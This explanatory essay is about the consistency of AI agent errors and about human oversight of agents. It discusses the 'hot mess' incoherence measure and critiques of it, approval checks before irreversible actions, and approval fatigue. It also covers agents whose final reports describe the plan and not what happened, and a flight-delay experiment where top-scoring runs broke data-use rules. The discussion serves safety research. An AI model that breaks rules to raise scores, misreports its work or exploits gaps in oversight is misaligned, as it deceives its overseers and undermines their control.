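Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If a coding agent passes a certain test in 90% of runs, its average result is 0.9, where 1 is correct. The squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.09, and the error-incoherence is 0.09/0.10 = 90%. An agent that passes in only 10% of runs has a squared bias of 0.81 and the same variance, so its error-incoherence is 10%. The second agent fails far more often but is more coherent by this measure, because error-incoherence reflects how inconsistent the errors are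 rather than how frequent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on multiple-choice questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because longer tasks tend to be harder, the researchers compared runs of the same task, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar.

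This still doesn't show that length causes incoherence, because incoherence may instead make an agent take longer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone is not the cause. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that the experiments don't settle whether the paper's conclusion is true.

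Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more coherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy.

Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number, so the average of four answers has a quarter of the variance of one. An agent can't do this with an action like deleting a database, because it can't return to the starting state between attempts.

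Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that they confuse their technical definition of incoherence with the ordinary meaning of the word. The objection is fair, since an agent could fail in different ways while pursuing one goal, just as a chess player can lose in different ways while always trying to win. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that inconsistent errors have at least three causes, which need different remedies. Hägele and colleagues' measurements are better evidence that errors vary between runs than that agents lack stable goals.

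### Plans as a basis for oversight

A stated plan helps a person predict what an agent will do, but only weakly, because agents often drop or change steps. Even when an agent follows its plan, the plan may omit the detail that makes an action harmful. A developer could reasonably approve the step "reset the test database", but whether it does harm depends on which database the command names. Agents have been found to repeat their sequence of tools more consistently than the details of each call, which suggests that these details are also the hardest part to predict.

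Human approval is most useful just before an action that the agent can't undo, when the person can see the exact command and its target. Reversible steps need less control, and a harness that stopped the agent at every departure from its plan would also block many sensible changes. Asking only about irreversible actions would interrupt the person less often, but they would still have to read each request, and someone who receives dozens may start approving without looking.

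An agent that works by trial and error is harder to predict, because each action depends on the result of the last. This matters less in a sandbox, where the overseer can let the agent act freely and then check the finished work before it affects anything real. The agent's final report isn't enough for this check, because it can describe the plan instead of what happened.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more independently an agent acts, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed trial to real use.

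### A capable planner with the wrong goal

Better planning also makes an agent more effective at pursuing a wrong goal. An agent that carries out each step correctly 95% of the time completes a 20-step plan in 36% of runs. At 99.5% per step, it completes the plan in 90% of runs, whether the plan is harmless or harmful. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend. Hägele and colleagues are concerned that, as models become more capable and their other errors shrink, most of the remaining error could come from mistakes in the goals developers train them to pursue.

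Repeated trial can have the same effect if the operator keeps whichever result scores highest. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, including the seven with the highest scores. An operator who drew 20 of the 312 runs at random and kept the best would end up with one of those seven more than a third of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka make no claim about what the agents intended, and the danger exists whether or not the agents meant to break the rules. Rejecting the runs that broke the rules before comparing scores solves the problem only if the operator can detect them.

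A consistent error is also harder to discover by running the agent again. If a question has only one right answer and the agent gives five different ones, the operator knows that at least four are wrong. If the agent pursues the same wrong goal in all five runs, the results match, and the operator can find the mistake only by comparing them with what the user wanted.
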